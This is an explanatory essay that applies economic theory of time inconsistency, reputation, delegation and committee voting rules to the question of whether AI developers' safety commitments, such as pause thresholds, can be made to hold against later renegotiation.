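# Can institutions make AI safety commitments hold when developers would later want to renegotiate them?

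## When a safety promise is time-inconsistent

A safety commitment by an AI developer is a promise to make a sacrifice later if its models turn out to be dangerous enough. The developer usually names a threshold of capability or risk and promises to pause training, restrict access or add safeguards on reaching it. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the company can usually rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause. One reason, according to an executive quoted by Semafor, was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

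Economists have studied the general problem for about fifty years, mostly in governments and central banks rather than companies. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) examined what happens when a government picks the best available policy afresh in every period. They called a policy "consistent" if each period's choice is the best one given what has already happened and given that the government will make its later choices in the same way. Despite the name, the consistent policy is usually worse than the best overall plan, which tends to require something in period 2 that the government will not want to do once period 2 arrives. Such a plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is best when made but its maker will prefer to abandon it later, even if nothing unforeseen has happened.

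Their simplest case is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. If people believed a government's announcement that it would build no dams, they would stay away. But they can work out that the government will build dams once enough people have moved in, so they move in and the government builds them.

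The mathematics isolates what goes wrong. Let π₂ be the policy in period 2, let x₁ and x₂ be people's decisions in the two periods, and let S be social welfare. The functions X₁ and X₂ give people's decisions as responses to policy (and, for X₂, to what they did earlier). By period 2 the decision x₁ lies in the past, so a government choosing then weighs only the effect of π₂ on S directly and through x₂. A government planning in advance has one more term to weigh:

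∂X₁/∂π₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The factor in front measures how strongly people's early decisions respond to the policy they expect. The bracket measures how much those early decisions matter for welfare. If either is zero, the choice that looks best on the day is also the best plan; otherwise the two differ.

Time inconsistency does not require a stupid or short-sighted policymaker. The Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that the result depends neither on a conflict of aims between government and citizens nor on the government's freedom to react to unforeseen shocks. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that a government with objectives of its own has the same incentive to mislead, but that this is unsurprising. An AI developer fits this less surprising case, since its shareholders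 and rivals are an obvious reason it might want out of a pause. The theory adds that the developer can be sincere when it makes the promise and still want to abandon it later.

### The promise in numbers

Suppose a developer promises to pause at a stated threshold. If outsiders believe the promise, the developer gains trust worth 10, because regulators hold off, customers sign contracts, and cautious researchers agree to work there. When it reaches the threshold, the developer will lose 6 if it pauses, or 2 in reputation if it breaks the promise. If nobody believed the promise, the developer gains no trust from making it and loses nothing by breaking it.

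| Outcome | Trust gained | Later cost | Total for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders believe the promise and the developer pauses | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Outsiders believe the promise and the developer breaks it | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Outsiders do not believe the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the day of the promise, the developer would accept a net gain of 4. On the day of the threshold, it already has the 10 whatever it does next. It would lose 6 by keeping the promise and only 2 by breaking it, so it breaks the promise. Outsiders can predict this, so they never trust the developer, and it ends up with 0. The developer would be better off if it could remove its later freedom to break the promise.

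In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) call what the policymaker gains by cheating "temptation" and the present value of what it loses afterwards "enforcement". A rule is credible only if enforcement at least matches temptation. In the developer's case, temptation is 6 and enforcement is 2.

Barro and Gordon's own model has a central bank that dislikes inflation but gains from surprising people with it. The bank's loss in each period is (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b are positive weights (b is an average, since the gain from a surprise varies). A bank that takes expectations as given chooses inflation of b/a. People expect this, so there is no surprise and the bank's loss is b²/2a. Under a binding rule of zero inflation, the loss would be 0. If people believe in zero inflation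 and the bank cheats, its loss is −b²/2a, which is a gain. Barro and Gordon then let people punish cheating by distrusting the bank for one period. This punishment also takes b²/2a from the bank, but a period later, so it counts for slightly less than the temptation. The ideal rule of zero inflation therefore narrowly fails. Reputation can support only a compromise with some inflation, which is closer to the ideal the more weight the bank gives to the future.

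Likewise, the developer would lose 2 in reputation by breaking a promise, so it cannot credibly promise a pause that would lose it 6, but it can credibly promise any safeguard that would lose it less than 2. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, holds that companies "cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement mechanisms". That is too strong as a general claim, since reputation does hold promises in place when keeping them involves only a small loss. It is much more plausible for promises that involve a large loss, which matter most if the danger is real. Reputation also depends on Stokey's condition that the game repeats and the players are not too impatient. A developer that expects the next model to settle the market may not care much about its reputation afterwards.

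There are two ways to secure the 4. One is to make the expected loss from breaking the promise exceed 6, through a fine, a forfeited deposit or the loss of a licence. If outsiders would detect a breach only half the time, the loss on detection has to exceed 12. Stokey's review shows how important detection can be. In the model she discusses, a central bank that cannot commit may do better to set policy by the exchange rate, which everyone can see, than by money growth, which the public must infer, even when the exchange rate is more loosely tied to inflation. AI thresholds plausibly involve a similar choice. Training compute is fairly easy to verify but is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is, while a capability threshold is closer to the danger but easier to dispute.

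The other way is to take the decision away from the developer and give it to someone who does not bear the cost of 6. Kydland and Prescott suggested a similar approach for economic policy, in which legislatures would set the rules, changing them would be slow and difficult "in all but emergency situations", and new rules would perhaps take effect only after two years. Such a delay would stop a developer from abandoning its pause this month, but it would also stop one from correcting a threshold it has just discovered is in the wrong place.

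### Four reasons to move a threshold

So it matters why a developer wants to revise a commitment. The table shows a case of temptation, where the facts are as expected and the same people are in charge, but the developer already has the trust it wanted and only the burden of keeping the promise remains. A developer may instead want to revise because of new information. If later tests show that a capability everyone feared does little harm, or that a safeguard does not work, keeping the old commitment would help nobody, including the outsiders who relied on it.

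A commitment can leave room for flexibility if it is conditional. In a footnote on uncertainty, Kydland and Prescott have the planner commit to a rule for how it will act on what it observes. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that tests will show the developer's pause would protect no one. The developer could add an escape clause, a term written in advance that suspends the commitment under stated conditions, to cover that event. The promise's expected cost would then be 4.5 instead of 6. Outsiders lose nothing by the exception, so the trust is still worth 10 and the promise is worth 5.5, compared with 4 without the clause. But this only works if somebody other than the developer judges the tests. A developer that judges its own tests will be tempted to find that the exception applies, and outsiders who expect this will give it no more trust than before.

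A rival's conduct is a third reason, and it is harder to classify. If a competitor pushes ahead, pausing may cost more than 6, and it may also protect the public less, because the dangerous capability exists anyway. A developer could have foreseen this and made its promise conditional on what rivals do. Outsiders might then reasonably value the promise at less than 10, since some competitor usually does push ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the underlying problem as free-riding: each company benefits when others invest in safety and prefers that others bear the cost. Binding one company more tightly to its promise does not remove that incentive.

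Finally, the people who decide may change. Stokey discusses governments whose successors refuse to honour their promises, and models a country in which farsighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. If short-sighted governments are likely enough, a simple fixed rule is worth having, because it restrains them a good deal and does little harm under farsighted ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an example from AI policy. A 2023 US order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, and the requirement disappeared after a change of administration. A new chief executive or a new majority on a company's board could have the same effect. This can happen without anyone being tempted in the sense of the table, because the newcomers may have wanted something else all along.

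Revising a safety promise is time-inconsistent in the strict sense only when the motive is temptation. A good institution should block such revisions and allow those based on new information, but a tempted developer will describe its reasons as new information. One test is whether the developer could have written the reason into the original promise and still been trusted. A developer could be trusted if it promised to pause unless independent tests cleared the model, but not if it promised to pause unless pausing turned out to be expensive.

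Making a safety commitment too rigid is also dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe the actor will follow through, and calls the ability to make such commitments "dual-use". It warns that AI systems' ability to bind themselves could prevent recourse in high-stakes situations and make extortion easier. A safety rule that nobody can change also prevents recourse, because it stays in force even if it turns out to require the wrong safeguard.

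### Why a contract may not be enough

A developer can sign a contract that penalizes it for breaking its promise, but the contract binds only as long as someone entitled to enforce it wants to. Suppose the developer agrees to pay an investor 7 if it fails to pause. Breaking the promise would now lose it 9, including the 2 in reputation, so pausing, at a loss of 6, looks better. But if the developer pauses, the investor collects nothing and may well lose money on the delayed product. The developer therefore offers the investor 1 to cancel the deal. The investor accepts, the developer loses 3 in total instead of 6, and both are better off. This is renegotiation, in which the people entitled to change an agreed rule replace it because they now prefer another. Outsiders who expect it will trust the contract no more than they trusted the promise alone.

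The flood plain example has the same structure. Once the houses are built, the residents want dams and the government wants to build them, so nobody who could insist on the "no dams" promise wants to do so.

Being released from the contract saves the developer 6 and costs it 2, so it will pay up to 4 for a release. The contract survives only if somebody with the power to refuse the release values the pause itself at more than 4. A larger penalty does not help, because the release cancels the penalty too. The people who value the pause most are probably members of the public, who did not sign the contract.

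### The parts of a voting body

There is a case for letting a group, rather than a single counterparty, decide whether to change a safety commitment, with rules about who may propose a change and whose consent it needs. In *Time Consistency in Dynamic Bargaining*, Riboni (2004) presents a model in which he claims a committee that votes repeatedly can substitute for a binding commitment. This may hold even when every member has a one-off incentive to deviate from the plan. The result depends on who makes the proposals and which policy is in force at the start.

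If a five-member safety board already has a pause threshold in force, that threshold is the default, the policy that stays if no proposal passes. A pause rule that lasts until someone repeals it is therefore far more likely to last than one the board has to renew every year. The default is endogenous if each decision becomes the default for the next vote, so a board that loosens the rule once must vote again to tighten it.

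The agenda setter, often the chair, decides which proposals the board votes on, and the voting rule sets how many votes a proposal needs. The board's five members range from A, who is keenest to loosen the threshold, to E, who is most opposed. Under simple majority rule, a proposal to loosen it needs A, B and C, and C is pivotal, meaning that C's vote decides. Under a four-out-of-five supermajority rule, D becomes pivotal, and the chair has to offer something that D prefers to the existing threshold. Under unanimity, every member is a veto player, meaning that the existing threshold cannot change without that member's consent. A chair with the sole right to make proposals is a veto player under any voting rule, because the chair can decline to put a change to a vote.

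These parts alone don't distinguish temptation from new information. If D rules out every change, the board will keep a threshold even when it is mistaken. If all five board members hold shares in the developer, they may be no harder to persuade than the investor was.

Formal models can show whether a given set of rules would make a promise hold, and which assumption the result depends on, but they cannot show that real directors reason as far ahead as the members in the model. Laboratory experiments test that more directly. The experimenter fixes what each player wants and changes one rule at a time, but the stakes are small and the horizon is only an hour or two. Older institutions such as central banks and treaties offer real stakes and decades of data, but their causes and effects are hard to separate. Even according to the Nobel Prize's account, which is sympathetic to the theory, central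 bank reforms were only "arguably" an important factor in the low inflation that followed.

The record of AI developers and AI law is the most relevant to this question, but it is short, and much of it consists of documents. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later wordings of developers' safety frameworks, along with the company's explanation where there is one. This can show that a promise was removed and whether the company admitted it. It is much harder to tell whether the company gave in to temptation or had learned something, because the new wording could be the same in either case.

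## Theory: a committee with a chair and a standing default

Even when a board votes only once, the outcome depends heavily on the default and the pivotal member. The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). The chair makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and if the members reject it, the default stays. Each person has an ideal policy and likes other policies less the further they are from it. In Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee* (2005), the model of a central bank committee reduces to a similar game when the committee meets only once.

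Suppose a safety board measures the strictness of its pause threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold in force is 0.8, and the chair now wants 0.3. If the pivotal member's ideal is 0.9, any loosening moves the threshold further from it, so she refuses and the threshold stays at 0.8. If her ideal is 0.5, the existing threshold is 0.3 too strict for her. She will accept any threshold within 0.3 of her ideal, from 0.2 to 0.8, so the chair proposes 0.3 and gets it.

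Between these cases, the chair gets part of what he wants. Let q be the default, m the pivotal member's ideal threshold and c the chair's, with c < m < q. The loosest threshold the member will accept is 2m − q, which is as far below her ideal as the default is above it. The board ends up with the stricter of 2m − q and c.

| Pivotal member's ideal | Loosest threshold she accepts | Result, from a default of 0.8 |
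|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Diverse preferences therefore help only if the pivotal member is strict enough. Replacing the strictest person on a five-member board with someone far stricter does not change the outcome under majority rule if the median member is still at 0.5.

The formula also implies that a stricter default can lead to a looser threshold. If the pivotal member's ideal is 0.6, the board moves from a default of 0.7 to 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.4, and from 0.9 to 0.3. The further the default is above her ideal, the looser the threshold she will accept in its place. A default of 0.6 would not have moved. A developer that wants its promise to last may do better to set it no stricter than the pivotal member will still want when the board reconsiders it.

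That is hard to arrange, because the outcome depends on the members' ideals when the developer reaches the threshold, which may differ from their ideals when they adopted it. If the prospect of a profitable release has lowered every member's ideal below 0.8, the pivotal member's ideal is below 0.8 too, and some loosening will pass.

### When every member is tempted

*Committees as Substitutes for Commitment* (Riboni, 2010) models a committee in which the default is endogenous and the chair keeps strong control over proposals. According to the abstract, a decision maker who joins such a committee can commit to a policy that he would abandon if he decided alone. Riboni describes the crucial ingredients as the discipline that comes from the endogenous default and the diversity of preferences within the committee.

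In the 2004 version, every member can be tempted, and it isn't obvious why diversity should help in that case. The following example is not Riboni's own. It has both elements of his model but is much simpler than a model of monetary policy.

A board has a chair and one other member, and both must agree to any change. The threshold is either strict or loose. In each period, outsiders look at the threshold in force and predict what the board will do. If they expect a strict threshold, the chair and the member each gain trust worth 10. Then the board votes. A loose threshold brings an immediate gain of 6 to the chair and 2 to the member, so both are better off in that period if they loosen it. The board's decision becomes the default for the next period. The discount factor, which is the weight of the next period relative to the present one, is 0.5, so a payoff of 10 in every period is worth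 20 in total (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on).

| Course of events | Chair | Member |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is strict and stays strict | 20 | 20 |
| The board loosens a strict threshold for good | 22 | 14 |
| The threshold is loose and stays loose | 12 | 4 |
| The board tightens a loose threshold for good | 10 | 10 |

The last row is low because outsiders who see a loose threshold give no trust until after the period in which the board tightens it.

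Once the threshold is loose, the chair will never agree to tighten it, since he would get 10 instead of 12. The member knows this, so she refuses to loosen it. Loosening would gain her 2 today but lose the outsiders' trust for good, leaving her with 14 instead of 20. Outsiders can work this out, so they trust the strict threshold, and it holds even though the chair and the member would both gain immediately from loosening it.

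The member stays firm because the chair is unwilling to tighten again after a loosening. Suppose the chair were a copy of the member, with an immediate gain of only 2. After a loosening, both would want to tighten again to regain trust. Outsiders would then expect a strict threshold next period whatever the board did today, so loosening today would not reduce next period's trust. The board would loosen at every opportunity, outsiders would expect that, and the trust would disappear. Two copies of the original chair would also fail to keep the promise, because both prefer 22 to 20 and would loosen at once. The promise holds only if one person's immediate gain is below 5 and the other's is above 5, where 5 is the value today of next period's trust.

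The chair also benefits from the member's veto, which gets him 20. If he decided alone, he would always choose the loose threshold, outsiders would never trust him, and he would get 12. So someone might join a committee to commit himself, even though he'll try to loosen the threshold at every meeting.

The default has to be endogenous, meaning that the threshold chosen in one period becomes the default in the next. If the strict threshold came back automatically after every period, the member could take her 2 today without risking anything tomorrow. She would vote for a temporary waiver every time, and outsiders would expect her to. Making waivers expire automatically would therefore leave the promise with no credibility in this model, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

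The default can also fail in other ways. If the threshold is loose when the board starts work, it stays loose. If everybody knows which meeting is the last, both members will loosen the threshold then, which removes the reason to hold firm at the meeting before, and so on back to the present. The outsiders' trust is also partly self-fulfilling. If they expect the board to loosen a strict threshold, they don't trust it, and the member has no trust to protect by refusing. So the default makes it possible to keep a promise but doesn't guarantee it. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia summarize Riboni's result in similarly modest terms, as making time inconsistency "less severe".

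In *Moral Cost, Commitment, and Committee Size*, Konrad and Huck show how a committee can keep a promise even if its members don't have diverse preferences. The committee has promised not to confiscate an investor's profits, but it would gain from doing so once the investment is made. In some situations, members who vote to break the promise bear a small moral cost. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all members behave alike, a sufficiently large committee keeps its promise. Presumably each member would rather leave the vote for confiscation to someone else, and a larger committee has more people to leave it to. Most voting models exclude this effect by assuming that members vote as though their own vote decides the outcome.

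### Why agreed improvements fail too

In the trust example, the member refuses a loosening because she could not restore the strict threshold later. She might refuse for the same reason even when the loosening is a good idea.

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia work this out for a committee with a chair and one other member, who can stand for the median member of a larger committee under majority rule. Their chair leans towards higher interest rates. Here the chair leans towards a looser threshold instead, which only produces a mirror image of their model. On a scale from 0 (loose) to 2 (strict), both want 1 when they agree. When they disagree, the chair wants 0 and the member wants 2. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal. They meet twice, and the discount factor is 0.5. If they agree at the first meeting, there is a 0.5 chance that they will disagree at the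 second.

If the members agree tomorrow, at the second meeting, they move to 1 from any default. If they disagree, the default stays, because any change would make one of them worse off. Today's decision therefore affects tomorrow's outcome only if they disagree tomorrow, and that possibility has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in today's calculation.

So if they agree today, the member wants to choose the threshold x that minimizes

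(x − 1)² + 0.25(x − 2)²

which gives x = 1.2. The chair minimizes (x − 1)² + 0.25x², which gives x = 0.8. Both think the right threshold today is 1, but each wants to enter a possible dispute with the default on his or her own side. If the default is anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, one of them will oppose any given change, and it stays put.

If the default is 1.2 and the board keeps it, the member loses 0.04 today and expects to lose 0.16 from tomorrow's possible dispute, for a total of 0.20. If the board moves to 1, she loses nothing today but expects to lose 0.25 tomorrow. She therefore rejects 1, even though she thinks it is the right threshold today. She and the chair would both be better off with 1 today and a guaranteed return to 1.2 tomorrow, but the chair will not go back to 1.2 if they disagree tomorrow. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia call this a "political failure", a term they take from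 Besley and Coate.

A safety board may therefore fail to correct a threshold even when new information convinces every member that it is wrong. Suppose tests show that the threshold of 1.2 is slightly too strict. The strict member may believe the tests and still vote against loosening it, because she expects an argument about the next model and wants a strong bargaining position.

The board does correct larger errors, though not always to the right place. From a default of 1.4, it moves to exactly 1. From 1.6 or anything stricter, it moves to 0.8, because the member wants to leave the default badly enough to accept the chair's preferred point. As in the one-vote result, an extreme promise ends up looser than a moderate one.

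The range in which the committee leaves the policy unchanged grows with the number of meetings ahead. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia based rough probabilities on the Bank of England's voting record, including an 80% chance that a disagreement continues to the next meeting. With those probabilities and an unlimited number of future meetings, the chair's stopping point moves from 0.8 to about 0.71. They also simulated a committee with six possible states of the world and gradually shifting preferences. The committee kept the policy unchanged in 75% of the periods when the state changed, whereas a chair deciding alone changed it every time. With a fixed default, the committee kept the policy unchanged in 0% to 51% of those periods, depending on where the default was.

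A fixed default would help with agreed corrections, since the board could move to 1 today knowing that 1.2 would return tomorrow. But automatic return is what ruined the promise in the trust example. So whether temporary waivers are a good idea depends on whether members are more likely to want them because of evidence or temptation. For instance, a board could allow self-expiring waivers only when an independent tester certifies that the facts have changed, and otherwise require a permanent change to the default.

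An endogenous default does not always make the strict member resist change. In the six-state version, she sometimes accepts a change even when the default is her current ideal, because her ideal may shift later and a default far from the new one would give the chair great leverage over her.

### A chair who can keep proposing

In the models so far, the chair makes one proposal per meeting, on a single scale. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study a chair who can make several proposals before a decision takes effect. In each round, the chair proposes an alternative to the current default, the members vote, and the winner becomes the next round's default. Only the last round's winner takes effect. Although the members are far-sighted and the chair cannot commit to future proposals, he gets his favourite policy from any initial default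 if there are enough rounds and preferences satisfy a condition called manipulability.

A policy is "improvable" if there is another policy that both the chair and a majority of members strictly prefer to it. The situation is "manipulable" if every policy except the chair's favourite is improvable. With a finite list of policies and no ties in anyone's ranking, the theorem holds in both directions. If the situation is manipulable and the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of policies, the chair gets his favourite from any default. If it isn't manipulable, there is some default from which he cannot get it.

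Ali and colleagues illustrate this with four policies, which could be safety packages. The chair has no vote, and three members rank the packages as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | w | x | y | z |
| Member 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Member 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Member 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z. All three members prefer z to w, yet with three rounds the board ends up with w.

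We can see this by working backward. In the last round, the chair proposes his favourite among the packages that a majority prefers to the default. If the default is z, he gets y. If it is y, he gets x, and if it is x, he gets w. With two rounds left, a default of z therefore leads to y and then x, while a default of y leads to x and then w. So when the chair proposes y in the first round, the members will end up with w if they accept and x if they refuse. Members 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so the proposal passes.

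The members all understand their situation, and they would all be better off if they could agree to reject every proposal and keep z. But members 2 and 3 prefer y to z, so they would break that agreement in the last round. The board therefore has its own commitment problem, which the chair exploits.

The example depends on a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Such cycles cannot occur if everyone's ideal lies on a single scale and people like policies less the further they are from their ideal. Every policy between the chair's ideal and the median member's ideal is then unimprovable, since moving it in either direction hurts one of them. With the earlier threshold of 0.8 and a chair at 0.3, the threshold survives any number of proposals if the median member is at 0.9. If she is at 0.6, the chair can lower it to 0.4 in the first round but no further. On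 a single scale, then, a lenient median member may still let the chair weaken the threshold, but the chair gains nothing by proposing again.

A package of measures offers no such protection. Ali and colleagues show that with three or more issues, and preferences that depend on distance from an ideal package, the situation is manipulable except in coincidental cases. From any package other than the chair's ideal, some small changes lead neither towards his ideal nor away from it, so he is almost indifferent to them. With three issues, these changes form a plane, which nearly always contains a direction that a majority likes. The chair proposes a small step in that direction and adds a much smaller step towards his own ideal, so that both he and the majority gain. He can repeat this until he is as close to his ideal as he likes, even if the members nearly agree with one another and he is far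 away from all of them.

An AI developer's safety framework can easily cover three issues: the capability threshold, the tests that measure the capability, and the safeguards that follow. A chair who could not get the board to loosen only the threshold might succeed by combining that change with changes to the tests and safeguards. According to Ali and colleagues, he can gain even by adding an issue on which the board already has the policy he wants, because it gives him more room to trade. With two issues, manipulability fails whenever the chair's ideal policy lies outside the area spanned by the members' ideal policies.

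The chair has more power if he can attach budgets or other transferable benefits to a proposal, because he can take something from one member and share it among the rest. The situation is then manipulable under any voting rule that gives no member a veto, including supermajority rules. The chair needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, where n is the number of voting members and q is the number of votes a proposal requires. With five members, that is three rounds under simple majority and five if a proposal needs four votes. Ali and colleagues also find that the chair does not have to pay anyone in the end, because the ability to offer transfers is enough.

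One response would be to require a separate vote on the capability threshold and forbid the chair from attaching anything else to it. This fits the theory, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a separate subject, and it should not be the chair. A threshold can also have more dimensions than it appears to. For a threshold such as "the model can give substantial help to an attacker", the board has to choose the attacker's skill, the amount of help and the test, and board members may be able to trade over each of those choices.

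### Deadlines and members who protect one another

The chair's power in this model also depends on a known last round. Suppose instead that the board can always reconsider, and discussion ends only when the chair stops proposing or the members reject a proposal. With the same four packages and a default of z, the chair now gets only y. If the default is y and he proposes x, the members know he will propose w next and it will pass. Members 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they refuse x. With a fixed last round, the chair could offer x at the end, because the members would know that no further proposal could follow.

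Ali and colleagues show that this holds generally when the list of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them. The chair does at least as well with many rounds as with one, and at least as well with one round as with an open-ended process. They suggest that a chair may benefit from inventing a deadline or a crisis. In a company, a product launch would serve as a deadline. If the board must settle a model's safeguards before its release date, there is a last possible vote, and a chair who controls the calendar can fit several proposals in before it. Initial uncertainty about the date does little to protect the board. When transfers are available and a simple majority decides, three rounds of notice are enough for the chair.

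A standing threshold for all future models looks more like the open-ended case. Ali and colleagues disagree, because a legislature can negotiate the policy for each future date separately, each time with its own deadline. Their argument is stronger for annual budgets than for a rule that a developer describes as permanent. But a board that grants exceptions one release at a time has turned its permanent rule into a series of decisions, each with its own date.

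Diermeier and Fong (2008) show in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* that open-ended reconsideration also gives members a selfish reason to protect one another. Three players divide six dollars by majority vote, and player 1 makes all the proposals. The default gives them 1, 2 and 3 dollars. If there were only one vote, player 1 would propose 4, 2 and 0. Player 2 would get the same as under the default and so would agree, and player 3's vote would not matter.

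If player 1 can make another proposal later, player 2 should refuse any division that leaves player 3 with nothing. Players in this model vote against a proposal only if it makes them strictly worse off, so a player 3 who already had nothing would not vote against a division of 6, 0 and 0. Player 2 can keep her 2 dollars only by insisting that player 3 keep 2 as well, and the outcome is an equal split. On a safety board, a member who cares mostly about cyberattack tests might defend a colleague's biological weapons tests for the same reason. If the colleague loses everything he cares about, the chair would need to offer him little or nothing to win his vote against the cyberattack tests.

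This protection extends to no more members than necessary. With five players, ten dollars and a default split of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, one possible outcome is 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0. Three players protect one another, and the player who started with the most ends up with nothing. Another possible outcome is 1, 3, 3, 3 and 0. Which occurs depends on what the players expect, so the model does not give a single prediction.

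Diermeier and Fong also find equilibria in which the members lose this protection. The chair picks his allies at random, so no member can count on being one, and takes almost everything over a series of proposals. These equilibria disappear if the members must first vote on whether to discuss the matter. For a safety board, that would mean giving members control over whether a threshold is open for revision, even if the chair still writes the proposals. The results that favour the members also require a high enough chance of reconsideration, and when that chance is zero, the game is the same as the one-vote game.

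Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an Endogenous Agenda*, extend the analysis to committees with several proposers and other voting rules. Discussion ends when no proposer is able or willing to change the default. They call a policy "immovable" if it stays in place once the committee reaches it. A policy can be immovable without being anyone's favourite, which is good news for a strict threshold. It survives because every change that could pass would lead on to something that too many members like less. In the example with four packages, both y and w are immovable, and the board's starting point determines which one it gets.

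Suppose one policy beats every other, meaning that for each alternative, a winning group that includes someone entitled to propose strictly prefers this policy. Anesi and Seidmann prove that the committee then adopts it from any default. If a looser threshold beats every other policy, the committee will therefore abandon the strict one. In their model, members care only about the policy the committee finally settles on. In the trust example, members receive payoffs at every meeting and outsiders respond to each decision, which is why a loosening that everyone wants today can still fail.

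## Theory: supermajority rules and strict delegates

Who sits on the board and how many votes a change needs determine whether a looser threshold can beat a strict one. A developer that wants its promise to last can therefore either hand the decision to someone stricter than itself or leave it with ordinary members and require a supermajority for any change.

### Appointing someone stricter

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) makes the classic case for a strict delegate. A government that would be tempted to create inflation can do better by appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation relative to employment. But when a large shock hits the economy, this banker does too little to protect jobs, so employment varies more than society would like. The ideal banker therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

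A simplified version, which is not Rogoff's own, shows both effects. The public first forms an expectation πᵉ of inflation π. Then a shock u hits, and the banker sees it and chooses π. Surprise inflation creates jobs and the shock destroys them, so employment differs from its normal level by π − πᵉ − u. The banker would like employment to be k above normal, puts a weight of w on inflation, and minimizes

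wπ² + (π − πᵉ − u − k)²

If the public predicts the banker's behaviour correctly, the result is

π = k/w + u/(1 + w)

The first term is inflation that everyone expects, so it creates no jobs. The second is the response to the shock. A stricter banker, with a larger w, reduces both. Suppose society's own weight is 1, k is 2, and the shock is equally likely to be 4 or −4. The last column omits a constant that is the same for every banker.

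| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Extra inflation after a shock of 4 | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 10.4 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The best weight is just under 2. A banker who is slightly stricter than society still responds to shocks almost exactly as society wants, and average inflation is noticeably lower. But a banker who cares only about inflation is worse than one who shares society's preferences. These results depend on the size of the shocks. If the shocks were 1 and −1, the best weight would be about 7, and even a banker who cares only about inflation would be better than one who shares society's preferences.

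For a safety board, the equivalent of a shock is new information about a model or a test. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, gives an example of excessive strictness. The economist Milton Friedman wanted the US constitution to fix the growth rate of the money supply. According to Rogoff, this would have been a mistake, because payment systems later changed in ways Friedman didn't foresee and made the demand for money very unstable. A threshold based on training compute could go wrong in a similar way if developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute.

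Another option is to give an ordinary person a stricter target. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* finds that, in a basic model, this works better than appointing Rogoff's banker. In the example above, a banker with a weight of 1 who aims for inflation of −2 instead of 0 will produce zero inflation on average and still respond fully to shocks. Society's loss is then 8, lower than with any banker in the table. Likewise, a developer could instruct an ordinary director to aim for a threshold stricter than the one it wants, adding as much strictness as temptation will later remove.

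This requires the developer to know how strong the temptation will be. Herrendorf and Lockwood's *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored* studies an inflation bias that varies with what wage-setters have learned before they sign their contracts. A strict banker is still worth appointing if targets and contracts can't remove this varying bias. A developer's temptation probably varies a lot because it depends on how close its rivals are. A fixed safety margin would therefore be too large in some years and too small in others.

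All of this assumes that the delegate stays in charge. Rogoff recalls that referees of his 1985 paper called an independent central bank a "superficial veil" that the government could remove whenever convenient. He answered that setting up such a bank creates barriers to interference, which may be enough. A safety officer has little such protection if the chief executive can dismiss them without anyone's consent.

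### Making a committee act like a strict delegate

A strict delegate is also strict about matters where nobody is tempted. In *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility*, Dal Bó (2006) points out that policymakers often control such matters too, and that a strict delegate may decide them badly. He proposes a large committee of randomly appointed members who vote after seeing the shock. Under certain conditions, some supermajority rule makes this committee choose what the median citizen's ideal strict delegate would choose. Where there is no time inconsistency, the committee can use simple majority and choose what the median citizen wants.

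Suppose a nine-member safety board sets the strictness of its threshold in whole units, where higher numbers are stricter. On the day of the decision, the members' ideals are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and the default is 7. The median member wanted 7 when the board made its promise, but temptation has since lowered her ideal to 5. The board votes on one unit of change at a time, and members support a change only if they strictly prefer it.

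Six members want to lower the threshold from 7 to 6. Under simple majority rule they succeed, and a second vote lowers it to 5, where it stays because only four members want to go further. If a change needs seven votes, the first vote fails and the threshold stays at 7. The board cannot loosen it without the vote of the member whose ideal is 7, so she has the role of Rogoff's delegate, although nobody had to find or appoint her.

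Then new tests show that the models are less dangerous than the board thought, and every member's ideal falls by 2. Eight members now prefer 6 to 7, seven prefer 5 to 6, and six prefer 4 to 5. Under the seven-vote rule, the board lowers the threshold to 5 and no further. The median member would have planned the same thresholds in advance, 7 without the new evidence and 5 with it.

| Votes needed for a change | Threshold without new evidence | Threshold after every ideal falls by 2 |
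|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 |
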